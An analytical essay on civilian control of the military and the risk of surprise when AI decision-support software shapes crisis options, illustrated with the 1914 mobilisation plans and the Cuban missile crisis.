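# Civilian oversight of military AI decision support in crises, and the problem of surprise

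## Civilian control, crises and two kinds of surprise

Civilian control of the military is the authority of elected leaders, and of the officials they appoint, to decide whether, when and how the armed forces act. Democracies build this authority into their constitutions and laws, and their officers generally accept it, but exercising it is harder. A president or prime minister rarely knows how an army mobilises, what a radar network classifies as a threat or why a program ranks one item first, and has to rely on people who do. In a crisis there is little time to find out. As armed forces adopt machine-learning software, leaders come to depend on programs as well as on officers.

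Suppose a neighbouring state masses troops on the frontier, and the prime minister orders a limited response, calling up only the reservists of two border districts. The chief of the general staff replies that no such plan exists. The contingency plan the staff drew up years earlier calls up the whole army, because each district's trains and depots depend on those of the others. The staff could improvise a partial call-up, but that would wreck the timetable for a full one if the country needed it a week later. The prime minister is left to choose between a full call-up and none. This example is invented, but governments came close to it with their mobilisation plans in 1914. Nobody disobeys and the prime minister keeps every legal power, but the staff had already settled in peacetime, for sensible reasons, which orders a leader could usefully give.

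### Authority and knowledge

Politicians hold authority over the armed forces because voters choose and dismiss them, not because politicians know best, argue Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, two American scholars of civilian control, in a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers. Politicians keep this authority even when they decide badly, which Feaver calls a "right to be wrong". Eight former American defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the same principle in *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter in War on the Rocks. Civilian control therefore does not guarantee good decisions. A government can exercise it fully and still start a foolish war, and an army that quietly sabotaged the order would be violating civilian control even if it spared the country a disaster.

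In 1997, Kohn set a stricter test for established democracies than having the last word. The test is whether civilians can "frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice", a passage quoted in *Agency Theory*, an essay on civil-military relations in Africa. The prime minister in the example makes the final choice but fails this test, because the general staff framed the alternatives. Feaver and Kohn conclude that leaders are entitled to hear workable options that fit their own purposes, if only to see how difficult those options would be.

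Feaver described the underlying problem in *The Civil-military Problematique* as wanting armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask, but subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. His later book *Armed Servants* (2003) explains why this is hard using a model from economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it. *Agency Theory* compares the situation to taking a car to a mechanic, who knows what the car needs but earns more from an expensive repair. Officers may similarly overstate a threat, or inflate the cost of an operation they would rather avoid. Feaver calls it "working" when the armed forces diligently do what civilians want, and "shirking" when they pursue something else, even if they work hard at it.

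Each side then acts with the other's likely response in mind. Civilians decide how much to delegate and how closely to monitor. Officers decide whether to work or shirk, depending on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely they think detection is, and whether they expect punishment. Feaver added the last of these factors. Economists had tended to assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it, which is not a safe assumption when the agent is armed. Monitoring can be light, as when civilians select officers for promotion or rely on journalists and rival services to report problems. Audits, compulsory reports and hearings are more intrusive, and taking back delegated authority is the most intrusive step. Punishments range from a private rebuke through budget cuts to forced retirement and court martial. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* reports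 the model's prediction that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be. If so, civilians will tend to look least closely at whatever takes the most technical effort to understand.

The invented prime minister fits this model awkwardly. The general staff was working, and a search for disobedience would have found none. Feaver does say that civilians want their decisions to be substantive and not merely nominal, and an audit could in principle have covered the plan, but somebody would have had to think to ask about a partial call-up. Software fits the model even less well. The prospect of punishment may influence an officer or a supplier but not a ranking algorithm, so a leader's incentives can affect only the people who build, buy and run the system.

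### Leaving it to the officers, or asking

People have long disagreed about how closely civilians should supervise the military. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), wanted civilians to stay out of military matters. Politicians would set the budget and choose whom to fight and when, and officers would decide how to fight. In return for this autonomy, which Huntington called "objective control", a professional officer corps would keep out of politics and obey any legitimate government. The appeal of this arrangement is that the army would be politically weak but militarily strong. Feaver and Kohn quote a journalist's version of the officers' view, "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us", and report that American military schools still teach objective control as the normal theory.

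Kohn objects that the bargain keeps soldiers out of politics in exchange for keeping civilians out of military affairs. The bargain also requires a stable line between the two, and Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, argues that new weapons and doctrines keep erasing that line, so civilians have to redraw it case by case. Feaver was responding to James Golby, who holds that officers have a special competence in judging whether an option is feasible, and civilians in choosing the ends. But Golby himself places the management of escalation where the two competences overlap, and managing a crisis is mostly managing escalation.

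Eliot Cohen, whom The National Interest's *Fighting Men* describes as Huntington's pupil at Harvard, took nearly the opposite view in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who questioned their generals persistently and in detail but did not dictate to them. According to the Claremont Review of Books, they also promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian leader decides.

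An episode Cohen recounted to PBS NewsHour shows the purpose of the questions. In January 1941, when Britain expected an invasion in the spring, Churchill read the report of an exercise in which the Germans had done very well. He asked how many ships and aircraft the exercise had allowed them, what losses they had suffered and where they had found their fuel. He was, in effect, checking the assumptions behind a model's output. The war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, and the exercise, taken at face value, was a reason to keep them.

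Cohen's interviewer objected that he had picked four brilliant men. He replied that an average politician can ask basic questions, such as what the government is trying to do and how. This does not fully answer the objection, because all four leaders won their wars, and a sample of winners cannot show how often questioning the generals helps. According to the course reader that reprints Feaver and Kohn (2021), American presidents of the Cold War sometimes directed operations and sometimes did not, with inconsistent results either way. Cohen's narrower point that officers disagree is stronger, since leaving military matters to the military does not help when the military is divided. The Royal Air Force's bomber commanders wanted to drop "Window", the British name for radar-confusing chaff, but its air-defence commanders feared that the Germans would copy it and use it over British cities.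 The dispute went up to Churchill because the service could not settle it.

### From the sensor to the head of government

Churchill could send for the officers who had run the exercise, but software now does part of the work between an observation and a decision. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options for a person who keeps the formal decision. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. The older kind applies written rules and gives the same output for the same input, for instance when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. AI decision support uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on large amounts of data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is often hard to trace how a given input to such a model led to a given output.

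Analysts traditionally searched satellite photographs, such as those of a railway yard near a disputed border, for tanks. An image-recognition model can now make the first search and mark what it classifies as vehicles, but if analysts look only at the marked images, they never see what the model misses. Analysts then compare the marked images with radar tracks, intercepted calls and social-media posts. Software can also combine these sources and look for patterns. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such platform, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which the company claims sends an alert when the data meet a condition the user has set.

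A military staff turns the analyst's finding into a judgement about what the neighbour is doing and a few alternative plans, or courses of action, for a commander. Decision-support software can generate and rank these plans, and suppliers also advertise AI language models for drafting the briefing. The commander amends the draft and sends a recommendation to the defence minister, whose officials shorten it again and add diplomatic and legal advice. The head of government may be told, in one page or ten minutes of talk, that the neighbour is preparing to attack and that there are three possible responses. By then the information in the photograph has been filtered, ranked and summarised several times, and software may have been involved at every step.

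It is less certain how far up this chain the software is used. Nadibaidze and colleagues found in September 2024 that most reported cases concerned the conduct of operations and battles, with few details about use at the strategic level. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) lists civilian leaders among the users of AI in decisions to go to war, but as a category in a framework, not based on observation of a cabinet. This uncertainty matters less than it may seem, because a model that sorts images at the bottom of the chain affects what the head of government hears, even if nobody in the cabinet room has ever used an AI tool.

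Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas with decision support a person can still refuse. The usual assurance about decision support systems, including the US military's Maven Smart System targeting platform, is therefore that a human decides. This assurance doesn't cover what that person knew. A head of government who picks the second of three options may not know that the software ranked a fourth too low for the staff to notice, or that "preparing to attack" began as a model's estimate with a wide margin of error. In Project Ploughshares' *Q&A*, Anna Nadibaidze adds that these tools can inform a decision indirectly as well as directly, which makes their role hard to reconstruct, and that the people who formally decide may have trusted the output too much.

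Human staffs also drop options and soften doubts without leaders knowing, as the invented general staff did, and a good AI system could shorten the chain by letting a minister query the data directly. But a staff officer can usually explain why an option was dropped, whereas a learned model may offer no comparable explanation. Its designers also have to fix many assumptions long before a crisis. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the American missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that its programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy weapons in advance and could never test the software under realistic conditions. He was writing about an older kind of program, but training data from past conflicts raises much the same worry.

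Experience may not correct the error either. Müller and colleagues compare advice on going to war with encryption. A failed code can be discovered because the enemy reads the message and acts on it, but when a system wrongly advises a pre-emptive strike, nobody can observe the peace that might otherwise have held.

### Crises and the two kinds of surprise

A crisis combines high stakes, little time to decide and a real possibility of war, each of which makes oversight harder. The signatories of the War on the Rocks letter concede that the American system is built for deliberation, though it can respond quickly. According to Feaver and Kohn, civilians put off decisions to keep their options open, while officers press for early decisions so that they have time to carry them out well. When events surprise a government, civilians ask for alternatives and officers lean towards one clearly defined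 plan, so each side can suspect the other of stalling. Trust would ease this, but Feaver and Kohn warn that leaders cannot build it once the crisis has begun.

Surprise comes in two forms. In surprise about the adversary, a leader fails to expect what another state or group does. Most of the literature on intelligence failure concerns this form, especially the puzzle of why attacks surprise leaders who were warned. In surprise about one's own side, a leader finds that their plans, forces or systems work differently from what they believed. This happened to the prime minister who discovered that there was no partial call-up, and to the senior American officials who in 2025 discussed an impending operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal with a journalist in the group. Müller and colleagues trace the journalist's inclusion to an automatic contact suggestion that had stored a wrong number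 on one official's phone. The officials did not understand the tool they were using, though its encryption worked and nobody hacked it.

An adversary hides its intentions and can change them overnight, so no amount of preparation will remove surprise about what it does. A government can, at least in principle, inspect its own plans and software beforehand. In practice, surprise about the adversary and surprise about the government's own systems can occur together. If an image-recognition model misses tanks in a railway yard, the adversary's attack surprises the leader partly because of a mistaken belief about how well the government's warning system worked.

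## What civilian leaders knew of the mobilisation plans of 1914

Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister in July 1914, faced nearly the same difficulty as the invented prime minister. He wanted to call up part of the army, but the general staff had a plan only for calling up all of it. The crisis had begun on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. On 23 July Austria-Hungary, sure of German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum. Francis Gavin judges in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) that any sovereign state would have found it difficult to accept. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and had an alliance with France. Within two weeks Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia and France were at war or about to be, and Britain had joined them.

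The word "civilian" fits some of the people involved only loosely. Nicholas II of Russia and Wilhelm II of Germany were hereditary rulers and supreme commanders, their ministers answered to them, and the German chancellor had no authority over the general staff. Elected politicians decided on war only in Britain and France. Some of the ignorance in St Petersburg and Berlin therefore arose because the constitutions gave ministers little right to ask about the plans.

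### A timetable for an army

In peacetime a European army kept only part of its wartime strength in uniform, in garrisons across the country. When it mobilised, reservists reported to depots, collected rifles and boots and joined their regiments, while officers requisitioned horses. Trains then carried the completed units to the frontier. The railway section of the general staff wrote the timetable in advance and revised it regularly.

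According to Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962), one of Germany's forty army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. The planners also calculated how many axles could cross a given bridge in a given time. Railway histories often repeat a figure of 2,150 trains crossing a single Rhine bridge at Cologne between 2 and 18 August, or about one every eleven minutes, day and night.

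If a commander wants to send one corps somewhere else after the trains have started, its trains need a place on another line, which other corps are already using. The corps also needs ramps at the new destination for unloading guns and horses, while its food and fodder are waiting at the old one. The empty wagons have to return for the next corps, so one detour delays several other units. Halting is no better, because it may leave the infantry at the frontier with its guns still two days behind. A staff can instead let the whole movement finish and then start another, or prepare a second timetable before the crisis.

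Austria-Hungary's experience showed that an army could mobilise partially by rail if it had planned to, but that a partial mobilisation was hard to redirect once it had begun. Its plan divided the army into a group for Serbia, a group for Russia and a third that could join either. It began by mobilising eight corps, around half the army, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy. On 31 July the chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to send the third group to the Russian front, but his railway officers told him that too many of its trains were already heading south. The troops continued to the Serbian frontier, and most did not start boarding trains for the Russian front until about 18 August.

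Soldiers also told ministers that delay would be ruinous. Van Evera (1984) collects such warnings in *Cult of the Offensive* and concludes that European leaders thought a lead of one to three days in mobilising would matter. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A German analyst wrote that a lost day could hardly ever be recovered. Ministers had no obvious way to test such figures during a crisis, and each general staff gave its government much the same advice.

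### Russia, 24 to 30 July

On 24 July Sazonov proposed mobilising only the four military districts intended for operations against Austria-Hungary, to put pressure on Vienna without threatening Berlin. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff only since March, asked General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilisation section, for the papers. Dobrorolsky objected at once. His memoir, as summarised by Frantz in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, gives the fullest day-by-day account of what followed. Frantz worked in the German state archive and wanted to show that Russia was responsible for the war, so his political comments need more caution than his times and dates.

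Dobrorolsky's first objection was that the staff had prepared no mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone for 1914, so officers would have to improvise one. His second concerned the Warsaw district, which bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Leaving it out to avoid alarming Germany would expose the northern side of the front against Austria-Hungary. Frantz adds that many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were due to assemble inside the Warsaw district, and that those two districts also supplied reservists to units elsewhere. If a general mobilisation became necessary a few days later, many men and trains would be in the wrong places. According to an eyewitness account in *Russian Mobilization*, mobilising the thirteen corps for use against Austria would mean "dislocating the entire machinery of general mobilization" and would leave Russia defenceless in Poland if Germany then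 joined in.

Dobrorolsky later changed the wording of this advice. In a second version of his memoirs, published in the Soviet Union in 1929, he wrote that the army could technically have mobilised the four districts without delay, and that the catastrophe would have come only if a general mobilisation had followed. Konstantin Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilisation as Provocation"), points out this correction and the assumption behind it, that war with Germany and Austria-Hungary together was the most likely outcome. The staff's technical objection therefore rested on a political forecast of what Germany would do, and making that forecast was Sazonov's job at least as much as Dobrorolsky's. If Sazonov had asked whether the partial plan was impossible or only dangerous if Germany came in, he would have had a question he was competent to answer.

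The difficulty was also temporary. Russia was reorganising its army, and Frantz reports that the staff expected each district to be able to mobilise on its own by the end of 1914. What Sazonov was asking for might have been possible a year later.

He still favoured partial mobilisation until 28 July, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and he gave up hope of avoiding a general war. That evening the staff drew up orders for both partial and general mobilisation for the Tsar to sign. On the morning of 29 July Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolsky the signed order for general mobilisation, with 30 July as its first day. Dobrorolsky spent most of the day collecting the signatures of three ministers. The interior minister was praying in his office. The navy minister could hardly believe the order and said the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany.

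By 9:30 p.m. the telegraph clerks were ready to transmit the order for general mobilisation, when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop them. The Tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from his cousin Wilhelm II and wanted partial mobilisation instead. That order went out at about midnight. According to Dobrorolsky, the Tsar said that the military had done all it could to obtain general mobilisation, but that he had decided against it and took full responsibility.

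The Tsar had changed his mind in one evening and the generals obeyed, but the reversal did not reach everyone in time. Earlier on 29 July, Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that the next day would be the first of general mobilisation. Frantz supposes that other districts received a similar notice, which would explain why General Scheidemann in Grodno, near the German frontier, began mobilising his troops on 30 July. Frantz thinks Scheidemann probably acted too early and on his own initiative.

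On 30 July Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov with a mostly diplomatic argument. If Russia was stuck in a partial mobilisation, he said, Wilhelm could extract a promise of neutrality from France and then attack while Russia was unready. Sazonov took this to the Tsar, who resisted, saying that he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths, but finally agreed. This time a civilian minister helped the chief of staff keep the ruler from reversing his decision. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich and told him to give his orders and then "disappear for the whole day", evidently so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind. The telegrams left a few minutes after six.

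### Berlin and London

By 1914 German leaders also lacked an option they might have wanted, a prepared plan for fighting Russia without also attacking France through Belgium. The general staff had kept two deployment plans, one sending most of the army west against France and one sending it east against Russia. Its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, let the eastern plan lapse in April 1913. His reasoning was defensible, since France was likely to help Russia and the staff believed it had to defeat France first.

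The general outline of the German war plan was no secret in Europe, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew that the army meant to go through Belgium, but not how soon. Moltke had dropped an earlier idea of marching through Dutch territory as well, so the German right wing had to pass close to Liège, a Belgian fortress city whose railways and river crossings it needed intact. The army planned to storm Liège in the first days with troops at peacetime strength, before the Belgians could strengthen its defences. By the usual account, Bethmann Hollweg learned of this on 31 July, one day before Germany mobilised.

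A Russian or French army could mobilise and then wait behind its frontier while diplomats talked. Van Evera gives the need to seize Liège as one reason why, for Germany alone, mobilisation meant war. The chancellor had been managing the crisis without knowing how soon after the mobilisation order his own army planned to attack a neutral country. His foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, was more badly mistaken. On 27 July Jagow told foreign ambassadors that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only in the south, an assurance that his government abandoned within days.

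The best-known episode came on the afternoon of 1 August, just after Wilhelm signed the mobilisation order. A telegram from the German ambassador in London seemed to offer British neutrality, and a guarantee that France would stay out, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east. In Moltke's account, he answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, that the plan had taken a year's work, and that changing it would leave the Emperor with an armed crowd without supplies. Wilhelm retorted that Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1870, would have given a different answer. Wilhelm halted a division that was about to enter Luxembourg, though a small detachment had already crossed. Late that evening a message from George V made clear that there had been no such offer, and Wilhelm let the western plan go ahead.

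Hermann von Staab, a German railway officer, disputed Moltke's answer in a 1925 book that used tables and charts to argue that the change was possible. He claimed that, with notice on 1 August, the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by 15 August and left three to guard the French frontier. Staab was defending the railway staff's reputation, and nobody tested his tables in a real deployment. He also did not claim that the whole army could go east, which Wilhelm had demanded. Even so, Moltke had treated the matter as settled when railway experts could disagree about it, and Wilhelm had no second opinion to call on. Wilhelm's own staff surprised him, because he expected an alternative that they had stopped preparing sixteen months earlier.

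In January 1906 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, authorised talks between the British and French general staffs. He told the prime minister and the war secretary but not the full cabinet, and most ministers found out only in the autumn of 1911. They insisted that such talks must not commit the country without cabinet approval, and the staffs carried on planning how British divisions would cross the Channel and which French trains they would take. By August 1914 the staffs' plan was the only detailed one for sending the army to the continent. Ministers could still change its scale, and they sent four infantry divisions at first instead of the planned six.

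Officers did not always tell politicians what they told one another. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister and a general, took a hard line in official meetings but made sure through informal channels that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. General de Castelnau of the French general staff told his government that the strategic moment would never be better, though privately he thought the army would be readier a year later. Both cases come from Marc Trachtenberg's essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, a forum on the origins of the war. In Feaver's terms, this looks more like shirking than anything in the German railway section, and politicians would not have detected it by knowing the timetables better.

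### War by timetable?

A. J. P. Taylor called his 1969 book on the outbreak of war *War by Timetable*, and Tuchman wrote that "the pull of military schedules" dragged statesmen forward as they tried to back away. The New York Review of Books went further in a 1980s essay on nuclear command, saying that the railways "carried the continent into war".

Political scientists have argued this more carefully. Van Evera traces the trouble to a general belief that attack was easier than defence, which gave leaders reason to move first, keep their plans secret and build them around speed. He counts the inflexible Russian and German plans, and the unusual number of blunders by statesmen, among the results. Jack Snyder, also in 1984, argued that general staffs favoured offensive plans partly because these served their professional interests, and that civilians who barely knew the plans could not correct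 the bias. Jack Levy, in a 1986 article on organisational routines and war, looked for the causes of the plans' rigidity in doctrine and the staffs' interests as well as the railways. On all these accounts, better-informed civilians might have had more options.

Trachtenberg has disputed this since the early 1990s, arguing that the statesmen understood well enough what mobilisation meant and that blaming generals and timetables excuses them. One of his arguments is that Russia tried to keep secret the preparatory measures it adopted on 24 and 25 July, which it would hardly have done had its leaders thought them harmless. The Tsar's words about sending thousands of men to their deaths also suggest that he understood the danger. Russia's ministers had already argued over it in November 1912, when Sukhomlinov pressed for military measures and the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected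 that they might lead to war.

Trachtenberg concedes that it is "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a political process that would normally have produced an agreement, but he points out that military measures had set that process going. Bethmann Hollweg assumed for days that Russia was bluffing. He changed course only when he learned on 29 July of the partial mobilisation, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. If Trachtenberg is right, the partial mobilisation that Dobrorolsky thought disastrous was having much of the effect Sazonov had wanted. Russia replaced it with general mobilisation about fifteen hours after Bethmann Hollweg's demand.

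An often-quoted remark by Dobrorolsky is weaker evidence that Russia chose war than it seems. Historians quote him as saying that after the decisions of late July war was "already a decided thing". Tarasov shows that English-speaking historians took this wording from French and German translations. The Russian is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to "the war was already predetermined", and could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects Dobrorolsky of exaggerating his own foresight. Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning found no orders issued on 24 or 25 July for units to move towards the frontier, so the early Russian measures fell short of a hidden mobilisation.

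Other historians think the dispute over mobilisation misses the point. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted war and were pleased when Russia mobilised first, because they could then present themselves as defenders. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, which makes the order of the mobilisations a distraction. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) argues more mildly that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk in backing a local war, and lost. If Fischer is right that the chancellor held the generals back for days for political effect, and accepted a military disadvantage in doing so, then at least one civilian resisted the mobilisation timetable quite successfully.

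Leaders' ignorance of the mobilisation plans explains several episodes well. Sazonov proposed a measure for which no plan existed, Jagow gave an assurance that his government could not keep, Bethmann Hollweg heard of Liège a day before mobilisation, and Wilhelm asked for an eastern deployment that the staff had abandoned. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the final Russian decision, because by the afternoon of 30 July the Tsar and Sazonov had heard the objections repeatedly, had tried the alternative and knew that they were probably choosing war. Nicholas does, however, seem to have misunderstood Germany's plan. On 31 July he telegraphed Wilhelm that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued. He may have meant it, because a mobilised Russian army could wait, but he seems not to have grasped that a German one could not.

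Better-informed leaders might still have gone to war. If Sazonov had understood on 24 July that the staff would accept only a general mobilisation, he might have avoided using military pressure altogether, or asked for the general order several days sooner. Knowing about Liège would have given Bethmann Hollweg time to object, but Wilhelm could have overruled him. Knowledge of the plans would have given leaders more options or at least made the consequences of their choices clear, but some of them were willing to fight.

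### Railways and newer technology

The July crisis has nevertheless served as a warning. It troubled John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. William Odom, the general who drafted an American directive on nuclear war planning in 1980, had read a history of 1914 and found it uncomfortably familiar. "You tend to do the things you are organized to do," he told a Harvard seminar, according to The New York Review of Books. The American nuclear war plan of 1961 was all-or-nothing, like the Russian mobilisation plan that Sazonov faced.

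Gavin compares railways with cyber capabilities and finds real similarities. Both began as civilian technologies with military uses, both matter mainly by making other forces more effective, and both shorten the time for decisions. But tracks and rolling stock are visible, countable and hard to redirect, so a competent intelligence service could estimate what a rival's railways would do, whereas cyber capabilities are easy to hide, hard to measure before use and quick to change. Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit" and adds that political rivalry, not railways, caused the First World War.

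For AI decision support, the more relevant precedent is Berlin, where specialists dropped an option in peacetime and nobody told the person who would later want it. The rigidity of the 1914 railway timetables is a poor guide to such systems, because an engineer can alter or switch off software far faster than anyone could reroute an army.

Gavin was most struck by how few institutions Europe had for deliberation in 1914, including bodies where the civilian and military sides of a government could compare plans. He suggests that something like a modern national security council might have kept the crisis from escalating, even if the underlying rivalries had remained. Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence came closest to one. In August 1911 the committee heard the army's plan to fight beside France, with maps and timetables. Ministers questioned the generals about it, but the prime minister,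 H. H. Asquith, had not invited the colleagues most likely to object.

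## Orders and standing procedures in the Cuban missile crisis

John F. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August* before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and he suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, read it too. According to *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988), his naval aide recalled that he wanted them to "think, not just plow ahead". Kennedy had also learned to watch military moves closely after the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. During the crisis he learned about the main war plans fairly quickly, mostly by asking. He and his advisers knew much less about standing procedures, the rules units follow in a given situation without a new order.

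The crisis began for Kennedy on 16 October, when he learned that U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered advisers in an Executive Committee, or ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of weapons shipments, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. On 28 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had taped many of the meetings, so historians can check participants' later claims about what they knew.

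### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey

The United States had deployed fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey under a treaty that Chang and Kornbluh (1998) date to 28 October 1959. Turkey owned the missiles, and the United States kept custody of the warheads. Kennedy worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might hit the Jupiter sites, and that the crews might take this for the start of a general war and fire. On 20 October 1962 he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders that the crews were not to fire without the president's personal authorisation, even under attack.

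Two days later, in a meeting from 11:47 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. (Zelikow and May, *John F. Kennedy*), Kennedy asked whether this had happened. According to the historian Sheldon Stern's account of the tape (*October 22*, History News Network), Nitze replied that the Chiefs said such instructions were already out and objected to repeating them because this would compromise their standing instructions. He added, also from the Chiefs' paper, that the rules required immediate execution of the "EDP" if the Soviet Union made a nuclear attack on NATO. Kennedy asked what that was. "The European Defense Plan," Nitze said, "which is nuclear war."

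Nitze insisted that nothing could be launched without a presidential order. But the Chiefs' paper described two rules, one requiring the crews to wait for the president and the other requiring NATO to carry out its war plan at once. A crew whose base had just been hit would have had to judge which rule applied. Kennedy told Nitze to send the order again. Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, instructed the NATO commander to make sure nobody fired the Jupiters without the president's authorisation. American custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried.

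Kennedy had to ask a second time to learn that no new order had gone out. The Miller Center's *Meeting of Berlin Group on Crisis Planning* lists no serving officer among the participants, so Nitze had to defend a procedure he had not written. The Chiefs may well have been right that the crews would wait. The tape is not enough to tell, but repeating the order took almost no effort.

A better-known but less reliable story about the Jupiters comes from *Thirteen Days*, the memoir of Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. He wrote that the president had ordered the missiles out of Turkey well before the crisis and was angry to find them still there, and the story became a stock example of a bureaucracy ignoring a president. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, finds instead that President Kennedy was partly responsible for installing them.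 Stern, who has written three books on the tapes, argues in History News Network that historians should no longer treat *Thirteen Days* as a reliable account of the ExComm meetings.

### Stopping ships

Kennedy intended the blockade as a message to Khrushchev and wanted to decide himself which ships to stop and when. The Navy had long-established procedures for stopping ships. A warship would signal the vessel to halt, fire across its bow if it kept going, then disable its rudder and board it. These procedures did not account for how a leader in Moscow might interpret the first shot.

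Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon on the evening of 23 or 24 October, depending on the account. The journalist Elie Abel published the best-known version in 1966. In it, McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, how the Navy would stop the first Soviet ship, whether the American ships had Russian speakers aboard, and what they would do if the ship did not halt. Anderson held up a manual of naval regulations and said it was all in there. McNamara answered that he wanted to know what Anderson would do now. Anderson suggested the secretary go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Anderson later disputed the story's tone, but not that they had argued.

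McNamara asked why a marker on the chart showed an American ship far from the blockade line. The ship was tracking a Soviet submarine, and Anderson did not want to explain this in front of a crowded room. His reticence was reasonable, but it looked like evasion to McNamara. Before leaving, McNamara made clear that the Navy was not to fire without his permission.

Anderson's place in the chain of command was irregular. Under a 1958 reorganisation, orders were supposed to run from the president to the secretary of defense and then directly to the regional commander, here the admiral commanding in the Atlantic. Bouchard found that on 19 October the Joint Chiefs had made Anderson their executive agent for the Cuban operations, and that McNamara passed his orders to Taylor, who passed them to Anderson. The scale of the operation probably made some such arrangement unavoidable, but it differed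 from the command structure in the statute.

The political scientist Graham Allison made the argument famous. His paper *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) and his book *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained government action partly as the output of organisations following routines. In his account, Kennedy ordered the blockade line drawn closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and the Navy apparently left it where it was. Dan Caldwell checked this against naval records in 1978 and found no support for the charge of disobedience. Bouchard describes Kennedy's intervention on 23 October only as "some sort of order" to delay the first boardings. Allison and Philip Zelikow rewrote the book in 1999 using the White House tapes.

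Later research also revised the account of 24 October, when ExComm believed that Soviet ships were about to reach the quarantine line. Michael Dobbs plotted the ships' positions in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and showed that the most important ones had turned back the day before and were hundreds of miles away. The Navy had early signs of this from radio direction-finding, but its staff had an ordinary professional reluctance to pass on unverified reports and wanted firmer confirmation before telling McNamara. So the Navy did withhold information from its civilian superiors, though on a different matter from the one Allison identified.

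President Kennedy made every boarding decision, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987). He let a Soviet tanker through, and the first ship the Navy boarded, on 26 October, was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter. Stopping it demonstrated the blockade without humiliating a Soviet captain.

### Signalling to submarines

The Navy could hail surface ships by flag or radio, but it needed another way to signal a submerged submarine. On the morning of 24 October it was tracking a Soviet submarine between two Soviet ships, and McNamara described its plan to ExComm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary, American ships would first signal the submarine by sonar to surface. If it refused, they would drop small explosive charges until it did. Kennedy is uneasy on the tape, saying that he does not want a submarine to be the first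 Soviet vessel the United States attacks and would much prefer a merchant ship. McNamara replied that holding back would be extremely dangerous, because the submarine might sink an American ship.

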